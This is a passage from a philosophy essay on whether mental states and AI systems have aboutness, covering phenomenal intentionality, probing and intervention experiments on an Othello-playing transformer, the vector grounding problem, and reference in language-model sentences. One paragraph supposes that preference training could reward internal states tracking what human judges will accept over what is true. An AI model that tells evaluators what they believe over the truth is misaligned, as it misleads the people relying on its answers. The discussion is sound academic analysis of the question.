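The word "possible" matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the theory as a claim about actual intentional states, so a defender could admit that an imaginary duplicate has thoughts without experience. Bourget can't admit that it has underived thoughts. But Kriegel points out that Bourget's view lets unconscious states derive their content from one another. If the duplicate's states could do this, they would have content that didn't come from experience, though it is hard to see how any content could arise if each state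 only got its content from another.

### A soul in an empty world

Charles Siewert argues that experience is sufficient for aboutness because experiences can be inaccurate. If it looks to somebody as if there is something square ahead, and there isn't, the experience is inaccurate. Siewert thinks the way things look is enough to make it inaccurate, without any interpretation. This would explain error without appealing to normal causes or to ancestors. Brie Gertler objects that the same facts fit the opposite explanation, on which having a certain content brings a certain feeling with it.

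Kriegel imagines a disembodied soul with an inner life that feels just like one of ours, in an otherwise empty world. Intuitively, the soul has some of the same intentional states as we do, even though nothing outside it causes them and it has no ancestors.

The soul has experiences but no causal links, and the duplicate is the reverse. Even if everyone agreed that the soul's experiences are about things, the case would show only that experience is enough for aboutness, not that it is necessary. Nor would it refute Fodor, who offered only sufficient conditions. To deny that the duplicate has any content of its own, defenders of the theory must also argue that the duplicate's causal links and history are not enough.

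### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

One argument starts from the problem that causal links cannot settle whether a thought is about a rabbit or about the rabbit's undetached parts. As Kriegel sets it out, only experience has determinate content in itself, and the basic kind of aboutness must have determinate content, so only the aboutness of experience is basic.

Searle made a related argument from the fact that a person can think of Venus as the evening star without thinking of it as the morning star. He called the way a thought represents its object the thought's "aspectual shape", and argued that no unconscious fact about the brain or its surroundings could determine that shape.

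Relations among inner symbols don't determine what the symbols are about either. Mendelovici and Bourget (2018) show this in *Consciousness and Intentionality* with an example, adapted here. Suppose a thinker has inner names for a dog, Fido, and a cat, Tibbles, and a symbol for barking. We can reinterpret the symbols so that "Fido" names the cat and "Tibbles" the dog, and swap the two animals in the meaning of every other symbol. "Barks" then applies to the cat instead of the dog. "Fido barks" is still true and "Tibbles barks" is still false. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, so every good inference is still good. The pattern of inferences therefore can't determine which animal "Fido" names.

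This is a strong argument against the view that a symbol's content is just its role in inference. Fodor never held that view, and he could appeal to the causal link between Fido and "Fido". But a causal link wouldn't determine whether a symbol refers to a rabbit or to its undetached parts.

Experience can distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about undetached rabbit parts only if the two feel different. Terence Horgan and John Tienson believe that thoughts do differ in this way. Their example is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They think that understanding it one way feels different from understanding it the other way. Sceptics reply that the difference lies in the mental images that accompany each reading. When Robert Wilson tried a similar experiment on himself, his thought that George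 Bush was President came with sounds and pictures from a televised speech. After wandering around the room, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. Some versions of the theory allow thoughts with the same content to feel different, but if a thought had no distinctive feeling at all, nothing in the experience would make it about Bush.

The duplicate would also insist that it was thinking about rabbits and not about their parts. It would say everything that people say to show that their thoughts are determinate. So the argument must rest on what each of us finds by introspection, and people differ in what they report finding.

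Another objection to the argument is that it leads to dualism. According to the argument, the physical facts, even taken together, don't determine the content of our thoughts. If conscious experience determines that content, the physical facts can't determine what we experience either. Adam Pautz, who defends a version of the theory himself, objects to the argument partly for this reason.

### Getting colours wrong every time

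The other argument is that causal theories assign the wrong contents. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, describes reliable misrepresentation, which is getting things wrong in the same way all the time. She compares it with an aptitude test that reliably gives each student much the same score but doesn't predict success at college, as it is supposed to do.

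Colour vision might be like this. Tomatoes look as if they have a simple, vivid quality, but perhaps nothing has that quality, and they merely have surfaces that reflect certain wavelengths of light. If so, every experience of red is mistaken. The experiences would still be useful, because someone who always sees her car as red can find it in a car park. Mendelovici argues only that a theory of content shouldn't rule out this possibility, and doesn't try to prove in this paper that colour vision is mistaken.

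Fodor's theory makes this kind of error very hard to allow for. It explains the mistake about the cow by saying that the cow link depends on the horse link. But if nothing is red in the way that tomatoes look red, there is no working link with really red things for the mistakes to depend on. Fodor could say, as he did about unicorns, that it is a law that red things *would* cause the experience if there were any. The link between tomato surfaces and the experience would then have to depend on a link that has never operated. Mendelovici finds this contrived, and she seems right, since eyes that evolved to respond to reflected light might not respond to the simple quality even if something had it.

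Function theories have a similar problem. If colour experiences never occurred in the presence of the simple quality, detecting it can't have helped our ancestors. A function theorist could suppose that the world used to be coloured and no longer is. Even then, Mendelovici argues, the error wouldn't last, because our descendants' experiences would come to represent the surfaces they usefully track.

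The natural reply is that experiences of red represent those surfaces correctly. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the redness we see is vivid and warm, but a disposition to reflect light of about 650 nanometres isn't, so the two must be different properties. A causal theorist could say that "vivid" describes the experience and not the tomato, and this is difficult to settle by introspection.

Mendelovici's better argument is about evidence. If a causal theory were true, we could establish that tomatoes are red without examining a tomato, just by noticing that we have experiences of red and that these are useful or reliably caused by something. But whether objects have colours should depend on what the objects are like. Marc Artiga replied in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* that function theories can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, and that they have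 no objectionable consequences for whether colours are real. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) notes that Artiga accepts that function theories can't handle the "clean" cases, in which nothing is wrong except the representation itself, and that he denies only that this is a problem.

Fodor can't avoid this difficulty by saying he offered only sufficient conditions. If tomato surfaces meet his conditions and the experience represents something else, the conditions aren't sufficient.

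The duplicate can also sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, but nothing looks vivid to it, so this argument gives no reason to think that its states represent anything except surfaces. The argument may show that causal theories are wrong about experience without showing that they are wrong about everything else. Kriegel mentions that a function theory might be true of unconscious states while experience needs its own theory. On this mixed view, the duplicate would have original intentionality and would be right about tomatoes where the conscious woman was wrong. This view fits the evidence at least as well as the claim that all aboutness comes from experience.

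### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

People in dreamless sleep experience nothing, but they still believe that monkeys like bananas. Searle tried to account for such beliefs with his connection principle, which says that an unconscious state is intentional only if it could be conscious. The sleeper's belief meets this condition because the sleeper could wake up and consciously think about monkeys. But linguists explain speech by rules of grammar that speakers follow and can't become aware of, and Searle denied that states of that kind are really about anything.

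Fodor and Lepore ask what "could" means here. If it means only that a conscious version is conceivable, linguists can agree, since anyone can conceive of a pill that makes the workings of grammar conscious. If it means that some other thought with the same content could be conscious, linguists can also agree, because they consciously think about grammar in their work. To disagree with them, Searle must say that the very same unconscious state could have been conscious.

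Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is always true. A word on the tip of someone's tongue affects her guesses about its first letter and its rhythm, but a word she consciously remembers has very different effects. Perhaps no single event could have been either one. Similarly, a particular shout perhaps couldn't have been a whisper, though both can have the same content. They admit that this is a technical objection to how Searle formulated the principle. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, raises a problem that rewording the principle won't solve. Merely potential consciousness doesn't preserve a state's aspectual shape as actual consciousness does. If only consciousness can determine how a thought represents Venus, it is unclear what determines this while the thought is unconscious.

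Mendelovici and Bourget prefer to say that the sleeper's belief isn't about anything. On their view, it is a disposition to have certain conscious thoughts, and only those thoughts have content. They acknowledge that this depends on how one defines "intentionality", a term they introduce by pointing to conscious thoughts and visual experiences. Christopher Peacocke raised a difficulty for explaining beliefs by such dispositions. A man may sincerely think that women are his equals whenever the subject comes up, but treat them as inferior. We would say he has unconscious sexist beliefs, although his conscious thoughts suggest the opposite.

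A definition that excludes unconscious beliefs also leaves out much of what Fodor wanted to explain. After agreeing to give the lecture, he presumably believed for days that he would be on the three o'clock flight, and for most of that time he wasn't thinking about it. The duplicate would also have caught the plane. If successful predictions are the reason for believing in aboutness, they support attributing it to Fodor and to the duplicate equally.

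Some conscious thoughts, such as those about democracy or the square root function, also seem to have more content than any experience could give them. Brian Loar answered that such thoughts get most of their content from their connections with other states, including perceptual experiences. This is plausible, because once experience has fixed the meanings of some symbols, it is harder to swap the meanings of the rest. But a causal theorist can make the same argument with causal links fixing the first meanings. Many who hold that aboutness comes from consciousness also accept that a thinker's surroundings determine whether a thought is about water or XYZ, since the two liquids look and taste the same. Causal links then help to determine content on their theory too.

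### One mystery for another?

Fodor and Lepore complained that Searle hadn't explained why aboutness should depend on consciousness. Defenders of the view now offer some explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that nobody could have a reddish experience without representing redness, whereas it is mysterious why tracking something should allow a creature to think about it. This gives some reason to link aboutness to consciousness rather than to an arbitrary property such as relative humidity. But the argument is most convincing for colours, and it does little to explain how we think about abstract things such as democracy.

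Kriegel discusses a different suggestion, that a conscious state represents something *to* somebody. Tree rings represent a tree's age to a botanist only because the botanist has a separate thought about them. An experience presents its object to the person who has it without any such further thought. If this is right, the duplicate's symbols don't represent anything to the duplicate. Many people feel that this is what a machine lacks, but Kriegel says that the idea's appeal is mostly introspective and that a clear argument for it is hard to find. Millikan could answer that the frog's signal represents food to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. Kriegel doubts that this is the same as representing something to somebody, because the mechanism isn't a subject with a point of view.

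### What happens to Fodor's argument

Fodor said that if aboutness is real, it must really be something else. Many defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory agree, and say that aboutness is really conscious experience. Whether this helps Fodor depends on what consciousness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consciousness might itself consist in causal tracking, in which case the theory and a causal theory of content could both be true. Other philosophers think that consciousness is a basic property that a complete physics would leave out.

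| What consciousness is | How aboutness is related to it | Result for Fodor's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Something physical | Depends on it or is identical with it | All his premises can be true |
| A basic property | Depends on it | Aboutness is something else, but not something physical, and physics doesn't list all the basic properties |
| A basic property | Some of it is identical with consciousness | That aboutness is basic too, as Brentano is usually taken to have thought |

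The second case is consistent with Fodor's conditional but not with his physicalism. The third case is worse for him, because he said that aboutness "surely won't" be on the list of basic properties, and it is on the list if it is identical with something on it.

Fodor does not argue on page 97 that consciousness is physical, so he has no reply there to someone who thinks consciousness is basic. He would have to defend physicalism about consciousness separately, or show that some aboutness doesn't need consciousness. The second option seems more promising, because everything that persuaded him that people have beliefs is also true of the duplicate.

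### Machines without experience

If all aboutness comes from experience, a machine that experiences nothing has at most derived intentionality, however well it recognises horses and whatever it has learned. This holds even on the encyclopedia's definition, because the machine would be actual, not imaginary. On Mendelovici and Bourget's stricter version, its states would not strictly be about anything.

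This would overturn an earlier result about the survival robot. Its symbol for a kind of machine that its engineers never imagined seemed to have original content, because nobody had given it any. On this view, if the robot has no experiences, the symbol must get its content from some other mind or have none. Kriegel has proposed elsewhere that an unconscious state means whatever an ideally rational and well-informed interpreter would take it to mean, and that its content derives from the conscious thoughts of this possible interpreter. The robot's symbol might then have derived content even though no actual person had ever thought about it.

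The theory is compatible with artefacts having experiences, but it leaves open what a machine would need to have them. If Bourget is right, a machine that had an experience would have original intentionality from that moment, even if it hadn't yet learned anything.

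## A network trained on Othello moves: do its internal states represent the board?

Nobody has built Dennett's survival robot, so philosophers can only stipulate what goes on inside it. Researchers can, however, examine the internal states of a trained neural network. Such a network consists of many simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, start out random and change during training. Engineers choose the training task, but they don't choose what, if anything, the network's internal states will stand for.

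A much-discussed example is a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its internal activity.

### Learning a game from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black and white take turns placing a disc, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, but a list of moves records only where each player placed a disc.

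Li and colleagues used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They gave it a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc, and treated each game as a sentence. The network's only task was to predict the next word. Nothing in its input indicated that the words name squares, that the squares form a grid or that the discs have colours.

The main training set contained 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

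Memory of particular games can't explain the network's success. The researchers trained another network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with a probe

As the network processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations, for every move. A probe is a separate, much smaller program trained to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. The researchers got the right answers by replaying the games. If a probe predicts well in cases it was not trained on, the activations must carry information about the board.

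The researchers tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. A non-linear probe, itself a small network, got as few as 1.7% wrong.

A powerful probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore also trained probes on a network with random weights, whose internal states still carry some information about the moves. On that network, both linear and non-linear probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so most of the non-linear probe's success depends on something the network acquired in training.

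But a probe shows only a correlation, and correlations are easy to find, as Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The activations might carry information about the board that plays no part in the network's predictions, just as the thumping sound of a heart plays no part in moving the blood.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's activations partway through a computation. Suppose a list of moves leaves a white disc on E6. They gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to black, then let the network finish and checked which moves it predicted. If the predictions fit the altered board, the network must be using the information the probe had found.

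When the researchers altered a single layer, the next layer partly restored the original disc, because it also receives activations from earlier moves, which they had not changed. They therefore altered every layer from a chosen one onwards.

They scored the result by counting the network's mistakes relative to the altered board. If ten moves were legal on that board, for example, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. The network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes before the intervention and 0.12 after it.

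The researchers also tried altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average error was 0.06. No moves in the training data could have led to these boards, so it is hard to see how the network could get them right without combining separate information about each square.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding of the board in the same network. They trained probes to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly.

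This explains why the earlier linear probes did badly. A disc that belongs to the current player on one turn belongs to the opponent on the next, though its colour hasn't changed. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes weighted sums.

Nanda and colleagues called the two kinds of disc "mine" and "yours", but these are only convenient labels. The network predicts moves for both players, so neither kind of disc is its own.

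The simpler encoding also made it easier to intervene. The researchers switched a disc to the other player by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations in each layer. They could also erase a disc.

| Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for black, white or empty (Li and colleagues) | 20.4% of squares wrong at best | 26.7% with random weights |
| Non-linear probe for the same (Li and colleagues) | 1.7% wrong at best | 25.4% with random weights |
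| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.4% wrong at best | 38.2% when always guessing the likeliest colour |
| Changing a disc, possible board (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 mistakes per position | 2.68 without intervention |
| Changing a disc, impossible board (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 mistakes | 2.59 without intervention |
| Changing a disc by simple addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 mistakes | 2.72 without intervention |
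| Erasing a disc by simple addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 mistakes | 2.73 without intervention |

Many researchers describe the network as having a "world model", with the board as its world. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested this on seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board as well as how to play, and that the board features in the different models were very similar. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original experiments provided. At the least, it shows that the original result was not peculiar to one small network.

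Nanda and colleagues found that the network doesn't always work out the position before applying the rules to it, though the phrase "world model" may suggest that it does. From about the thirtieth move, the right legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may rely on shortcuts. Yet interventions on the board code still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 mistakes. The network probably has more than one way of predicting legal moves, some of which use the board code.

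### What a probe and an intervention leave open

Chalmers observes that most theories of content rely on two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, it represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at. A probe tests for information and an intervention tests for use, and the Othello states pass both.

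The state that makes a frog snap would also pass these tests, but we still wouldn't know whether it means *food* or *something small and dark*.

When Li and colleagues intervened on the network's internal state to change the disc on E6, they may have made the network misrepresent the game in its input, or correctly represent a slightly different game. The measurements are the same on either description, so we need an account of what the state is supposed to represent before we can call it wrong.

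The researchers' labels may partly settle what the network's internal states represent, as a programmer's intentions settle what a variable in an ordinary program stands for. Suppose we swap the name of every square with that of its mirror image across the diagonal from A1 to H8, so that "A4" becomes "D1". The starting position is symmetric across this diagonal, so every legal game remains legal, and the lists of random games fit the new names exactly as well as the old ones. Nothing in the network or those lists makes one of its states about A4 rather than D1, so only the researchers' labels decide between them.

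But only a few such exchanges work. If we renamed the squares at random, nearly every game would become nonsense. As in Haugeland's puzzle about the strings of digits, the pattern rules out almost every interpretation. A person who plays on a real board can also settle which of the remaining interpretations is right by pointing to the squares.

The history of the experiments gives a further reason to doubt that the researchers' labels supply the states' content. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues used the same weights as Li and colleagues but relabelled the states from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". If the labels determined what the states meant, the relabelling would have changed their meaning. It is more natural to say that both teams were trying to discover something about the network, and that the second team's description was simpler.

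### Fodor's conditions

A probe decodes one of the network's internal states, S, as "the current player has a disc on E6". On Fodor's theory, S means this if the current player's discs on E6 cause S, and anything else that causes S does so only because those discs do.

An experimenter who adds the right numbers to the activations produces S whatever is on the board, just as the surgeon with the electrode could produce "horse". This violates Fodor's condition, even though the same intervention is the best evidence that the network uses S. The natural remedy is to count only causes that arrive through the normal input. That restriction was hard to spell out for people, but it is easy to spell out for a network whose only input is a list of moves.

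That single input creates a second problem. If a tournament clerk types "E6" when the player chose F6, the network may go into S although no disc is on E6. If discs on E6 stopped leading clerks to type "E6", the typed word would still affect the network as before. The link between the disc and S therefore depends on the link between the typed list and S, and not the other way round. The theory seems to imply that S is about the list, much as it risked implying that "horse" means an image on the retina.

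Fodor can't give the answer he gave about horses, because the Othello network has only one way of detecting discs. He could point out that an enormous number of different lists produce S, and that they seem to share only the position they lead to. This suggests that S means something like *these moves leave the current player with a disc on E6*. If so, S is accurate about the list the network received, and only the clerk made a mistake, as the printer did in the encyclopedia.

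A program generated the random games as lists of moves, and nobody placed discs on a board, so there is no board for S to be about apart from the moves.

### What training selects

Function theories start from the network's history. During training, a standard procedure compares each prediction with the actual next move and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this amounts to selection. The states that track the board developed because the information they carry about it helped the network predict moves. Carrying that information is therefore their function, just as a child's symbol can acquire a function by guiding her successfully around horses.

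On this account, the altered state misrepresents the game. Its function is to track the position that the moves in the input lead to, and after the intervention it no longer tracks it. This error causes the network to predict moves that are illegal in the real game.

Function theorists can count training as a source of functions even though it involves no competition or reproduction. Natural selection needs a population of variants, whereas training changes a single network step by step. A child who learns from experience also changes step by step, and function theorists already accept learning as a source of functions. They need only say that the state is there because of what it did, and the interventions support this by showing that the state contributes to correct predictions.

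People also chose the task and decided what would count as success. But Li and colleagues did not design the board code or know what form it would take, and they at first concluded that it had no simple linear form. The survival robot's engineers were in the same position. The content of S depends on what helped the network succeed at the task people gave it.

The two training sets may give similar states different contents. In the random games, successful prediction depended only on which moves the rules allowed. In the championship games, people presumably looked at a board before they moved, so the next move in the list depended on where actual discs were. The states of the network trained on those games are therefore more plausibly about discs.

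If history matters this much, no experiment on the finished network can settle what its states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language model whose weights are set at random and happen to match a trained model's exactly. They call it Swamp LLM, after Swampman, and say that its states would represent nothing. An Othello network that came about this way would give the same results as a trained one in every probe and intervention. Ordinary copies are different, because their weights result from the original's training.

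On Fodor's theory, content depends only on present dispositions, so the trained network and its chance duplicate have the same contents. The two theories therefore imply different things about the duplicate, even if they imply the same thing about the network that Li and colleagues built.

### From Othello to language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly interested in language models, which learn from text written by people. These models process words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Harnad had asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning without an interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about vectors, and call this the vector grounding problem.

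They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. One is the connection between a word and sensory images, which was Harnad's own solution. Three others are connections between words, agreement between two speakers about what they mean, and links to a database. They argue that these four connect representations only with other representations. The fifth kind, referential grounding, is the one that matters, because it connects a representation with the thing it is about.

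They think that a state has this kind of grounding if it carries information about something in the world and has the function of doing so. The first condition is fairly easy for a language model to meet, because its training text comes from people who have dealt with the world and so carries information about it. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link with enriched uranium, which they have never come across and think about only because of what others have said or written.

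For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to the later stages of training. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further on people's judgements of its answers. In a simple version, judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this favours internal states that help produce true answers. Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on uranium and not just on patterns of words, so these states have a function that involves the world. A model that sometimes gives false answers can still have such states, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

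They also argue that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough by itself. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. The Othello network is their main example. They admit that games are a special case, because the rules are fixed and the possible positions are clearly defined. Ordinary text is much messier, and they expect networks to form states that track the situation only in limited domains. In a Brains blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this second argument as more tentative.

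The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) maintains that a language model can meet both conditions without a body or any input except text. By "intrinsic" meaning, Coelho Mollo and Millière mean content that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. They accept that a language model's states about uranium get their content through people whose words already had content. On a strict definition, such states have derived intentionality, but so do most people's thoughts about uranium. If we follow Adams and Aizawa and call content derived only when one mind imposes it on another's symbols, neither case clearly counts as derived. The Othello network trained on random games is a simpler case, because nobody meant anything by the moves.

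### Objections to the argument from training

Grindrod objected in 2024 that later training adds only marginally to what language models can do, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. Some very simple animals, for example, have states with content. This is a good reply, but their view has a surprising result in a case they imagine, where two models have identical weights but one got them by luck, without the later training. Both would give the same answers about uranium, but some of the states behind those answers would have content in only the model that had the later training.

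A more serious problem is that the later training rewards the answers judges choose, and a judge chooses the true answer only if she believes it. A state that tracks what judges will accept would be as useful as one that tracks the truth, and more useful whenever the judges are wrong. This resembles the dispute about the frog and the difficulty about a teacher's approval, since what the judges accept depends on beliefs and intentions that already have content.

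Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the judges are right often enough for the truth to explain their choices. That may be less true for difficult facts than for simple ones. The Othello network avoids this problem, because nobody's opinion decides whether a prediction matches the next move in the list. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to recent systems for controlling robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training connects what the system perceives with what it does. They think some internal states in these systems last because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way.

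Two readers of the post raised a more general objection. The first argued that meaning always comes from the people who write the text, set the goals and interpret the results. More complicated causes would not change this, the reader said, because a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything. Fodor and Searle disagree about whether content requires more than causes and history, and the reader asserts an answer without giving a new argument.

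The second reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device that can, for example, compare an oven's temperature with a target and adjust the heat. People tune both until they perform well, so on this account both should have states with content. One difference is that an engineer decides in advance which signal in the controller corresponds to the temperature, but nobody decided which activations in the Othello network would correspond to E6. This difference is relevant to where the content comes from, but it doesn't show that the controller has none. A defender of the account might therefore have to accept that content is quite common, and critics like Burge will regard that consequence as a reason to reject the account.

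Cojocariu (2026) raises a different objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that language can produce only concepts *about* grounding, not grounding itself. In his view, Coelho Mollo and Millière have therefore added another description without solving the problem. This seems to ask too much of a theory. A description of digestion doesn't digest anything, but it can still be a correct account of digestion. Cojocariu also thinks that treating everything as a representation leaves out an organism's encounter with the world before it has language. If aboutness requires that encounter, the Othello network lacks something essential, but we would need to know why aboutness requires it.

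### Are these states beliefs?

A state can have content without being a belief. Chalmers calls beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because they are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. He argues that researchers who want to understand AI systems should try to identify these attitudes. Researchers could know that a system's activity involves the concept of an earthquake, for example, without knowing whether the system believes that an earthquake has happened or wants one to happen.

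Chalmers says that the Othello network in effect has propositional attitudes about what is on each square. If so, they resemble beliefs more than desires. A system that desires something tends to act in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true, but S affects only which moves the network predicts and doesn't lead the network to get a disc onto E6.

But S is a very limited sort of belief. A person who believes that she has a disc on E6 can use that belief to win, to lose on purpose or to describe the game to a friend, depending on what she wants. Hardly any of the everyday generalisations that Fodor expected to be true of beliefs are true of S.

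Chalmers allows for this by speaking of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which include a mouse's map of its surroundings and a thermostat's representation of the temperature. He hopes the term will avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. Its breadth makes his claim about the Othello network easier to accept, but also weaker. Someone could agree that S is a generalised attitude and still deny that it has anything important in common with Fodor's belief about his flight.

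The experiments on language models that Chalmers discusses show why the difference matters. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. By altering that layer, they could get the model to produce text that placed the tower in Rome and even recommended flying there to see it.

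Although this looks like changing a belief, the altered state seems to be tied to one way of phrasing the fact. When the input was "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not continue with "The Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would presumably get both phrasings right. It is therefore doubtful that the state's content is simply that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

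Other experiments come closer to Fodor's view that thought is built from reusable symbols. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activity, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". In the Othello experiments, by contrast, the researchers had to train a probe for each square and could find only what they had already thought to look for.

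Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, his name for using one system to list another's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will achieve it, and then the goal of making that move. He compares this with the problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974 of working out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Researchers can have nearly all the relevant facts about an artificial network, though nobody has all the physical facts about a human brain.

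They would also need a theory of content to get from those facts to a log, and Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete one. He suggests that AI systems could be a good place to test candidate theories. The clerk's typing mistake is a small test of this kind. After the mistake, a log for the network trained on championship games might contain the false judgement that there is a disc on E6, or the true judgement that the listed moves would put one there, and a probe would give the same reading either way.

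## A language model's sentences: do they mean anything, and by whose authority?

If a chatbot produces the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", most people would report that the chatbot *said* so. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* to show how much we can assume when we choose a verb. "Says" normally has a speaker as its subject, so it suggests that somebody intends to tell us something.

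A language model's sentence about Paris raises three separate questions. Does the sentence mean anything in English? Does the model mean anything by it? Is any state inside the model about Paris?

An English sentence gets its meaning from the conventions of English speakers. The dispute is over whether a particular occurrence of the sentence has that meaning when a language model produces it. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a sentence. The ant hasn't used any English, although a passer-by could read the trail as English.

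Whether a language model means anything by a sentence it produces depends on whether it has communicative intentions, such as the intention to inform a reader. Someone who reads aloud from a phrase book in a language she doesn't know produces meaningful sentences without meaning anything by them. A state can also be about something, as a frog's state may be about food, without leading to any sentences.

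### Words with a history

A common argument is that a model's words can't refer to anything because the model learns only from text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus eavesdrops on messages between two stranded people and learns to predict them so well that it can impersonate one of them. But it knows nothing except the messages, so it couldn't pick out a coconut even if it used the word well.

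In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied that people often refer to things they couldn't pick out. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) describes one of their examples, in which Luke reads an article consisting of a single sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved that result, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. He has still said something about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Peano himself. The text a model learns from has the same kind of history. If people's uses of "Paris" trace back to the city, the model's may too.

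Ostertag objects that a word's history can't settle what it refers to. The history of "water" helps to explain why the word doesn't refer to XYZ, since English speakers' use of it goes back to H2O and not to XYZ. But wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. If we add that English speakers defer to chemists, who can tell the two apart, we still need to explain which of the chemists' uses everybody else defers to. Ostertag replies that chemists also use the word to ask for glasses of drinking water, and that even in the laboratory they use it more strictly for some experiments than for others.

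This counts against any complete theory of reference that relies only on history, but Mandelkern and Linzen need only show that a model can take over a reference that people have already fixed. Whatever makes "water" refer to H2O when English speakers use it, perhaps including their intentions, did so before any model processed the word.

Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that someone who learns a name takes over its reference only if he intends to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam required a similar intention for words like "water". Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention would have to be very slight, hardly more than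 an intention to belong to the linguistic community. They leave open whether a model can have one.

Kripke's aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the link between "Napoleon" and the emperor. It doesn't show that the link breaks when there is no intention at all, so it doesn't quite establish his requirement. Neither a model that produces "Paris" nor a parrot that squawks "Napoleon" has decided to rename anything, yet it would be strange to say that the parrot refers to the emperor. Anyone who drops the requirement therefore has to explain how a model differs from a parrot.

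### A consumer of other people's names

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) distinguishes the content of mental states from the content of words and sentences. He doubts that learning to predict text gives a model mental content about the world, because a model could learn to predict an invented language whose words referred to nothing. But he argues that a model's sentences can have linguistic content even if the model has no mental content, because everyone who uses a language relies on a system of meanings that already exists.

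He first applies Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans held that a community maintains a body of information about whatever a name stands for. Producers can add to this information because they have dealings with the thing itself, as Parisians do with Paris. Consumers only pick up the information and use the name, as everybody alive today does with "Aristotle".

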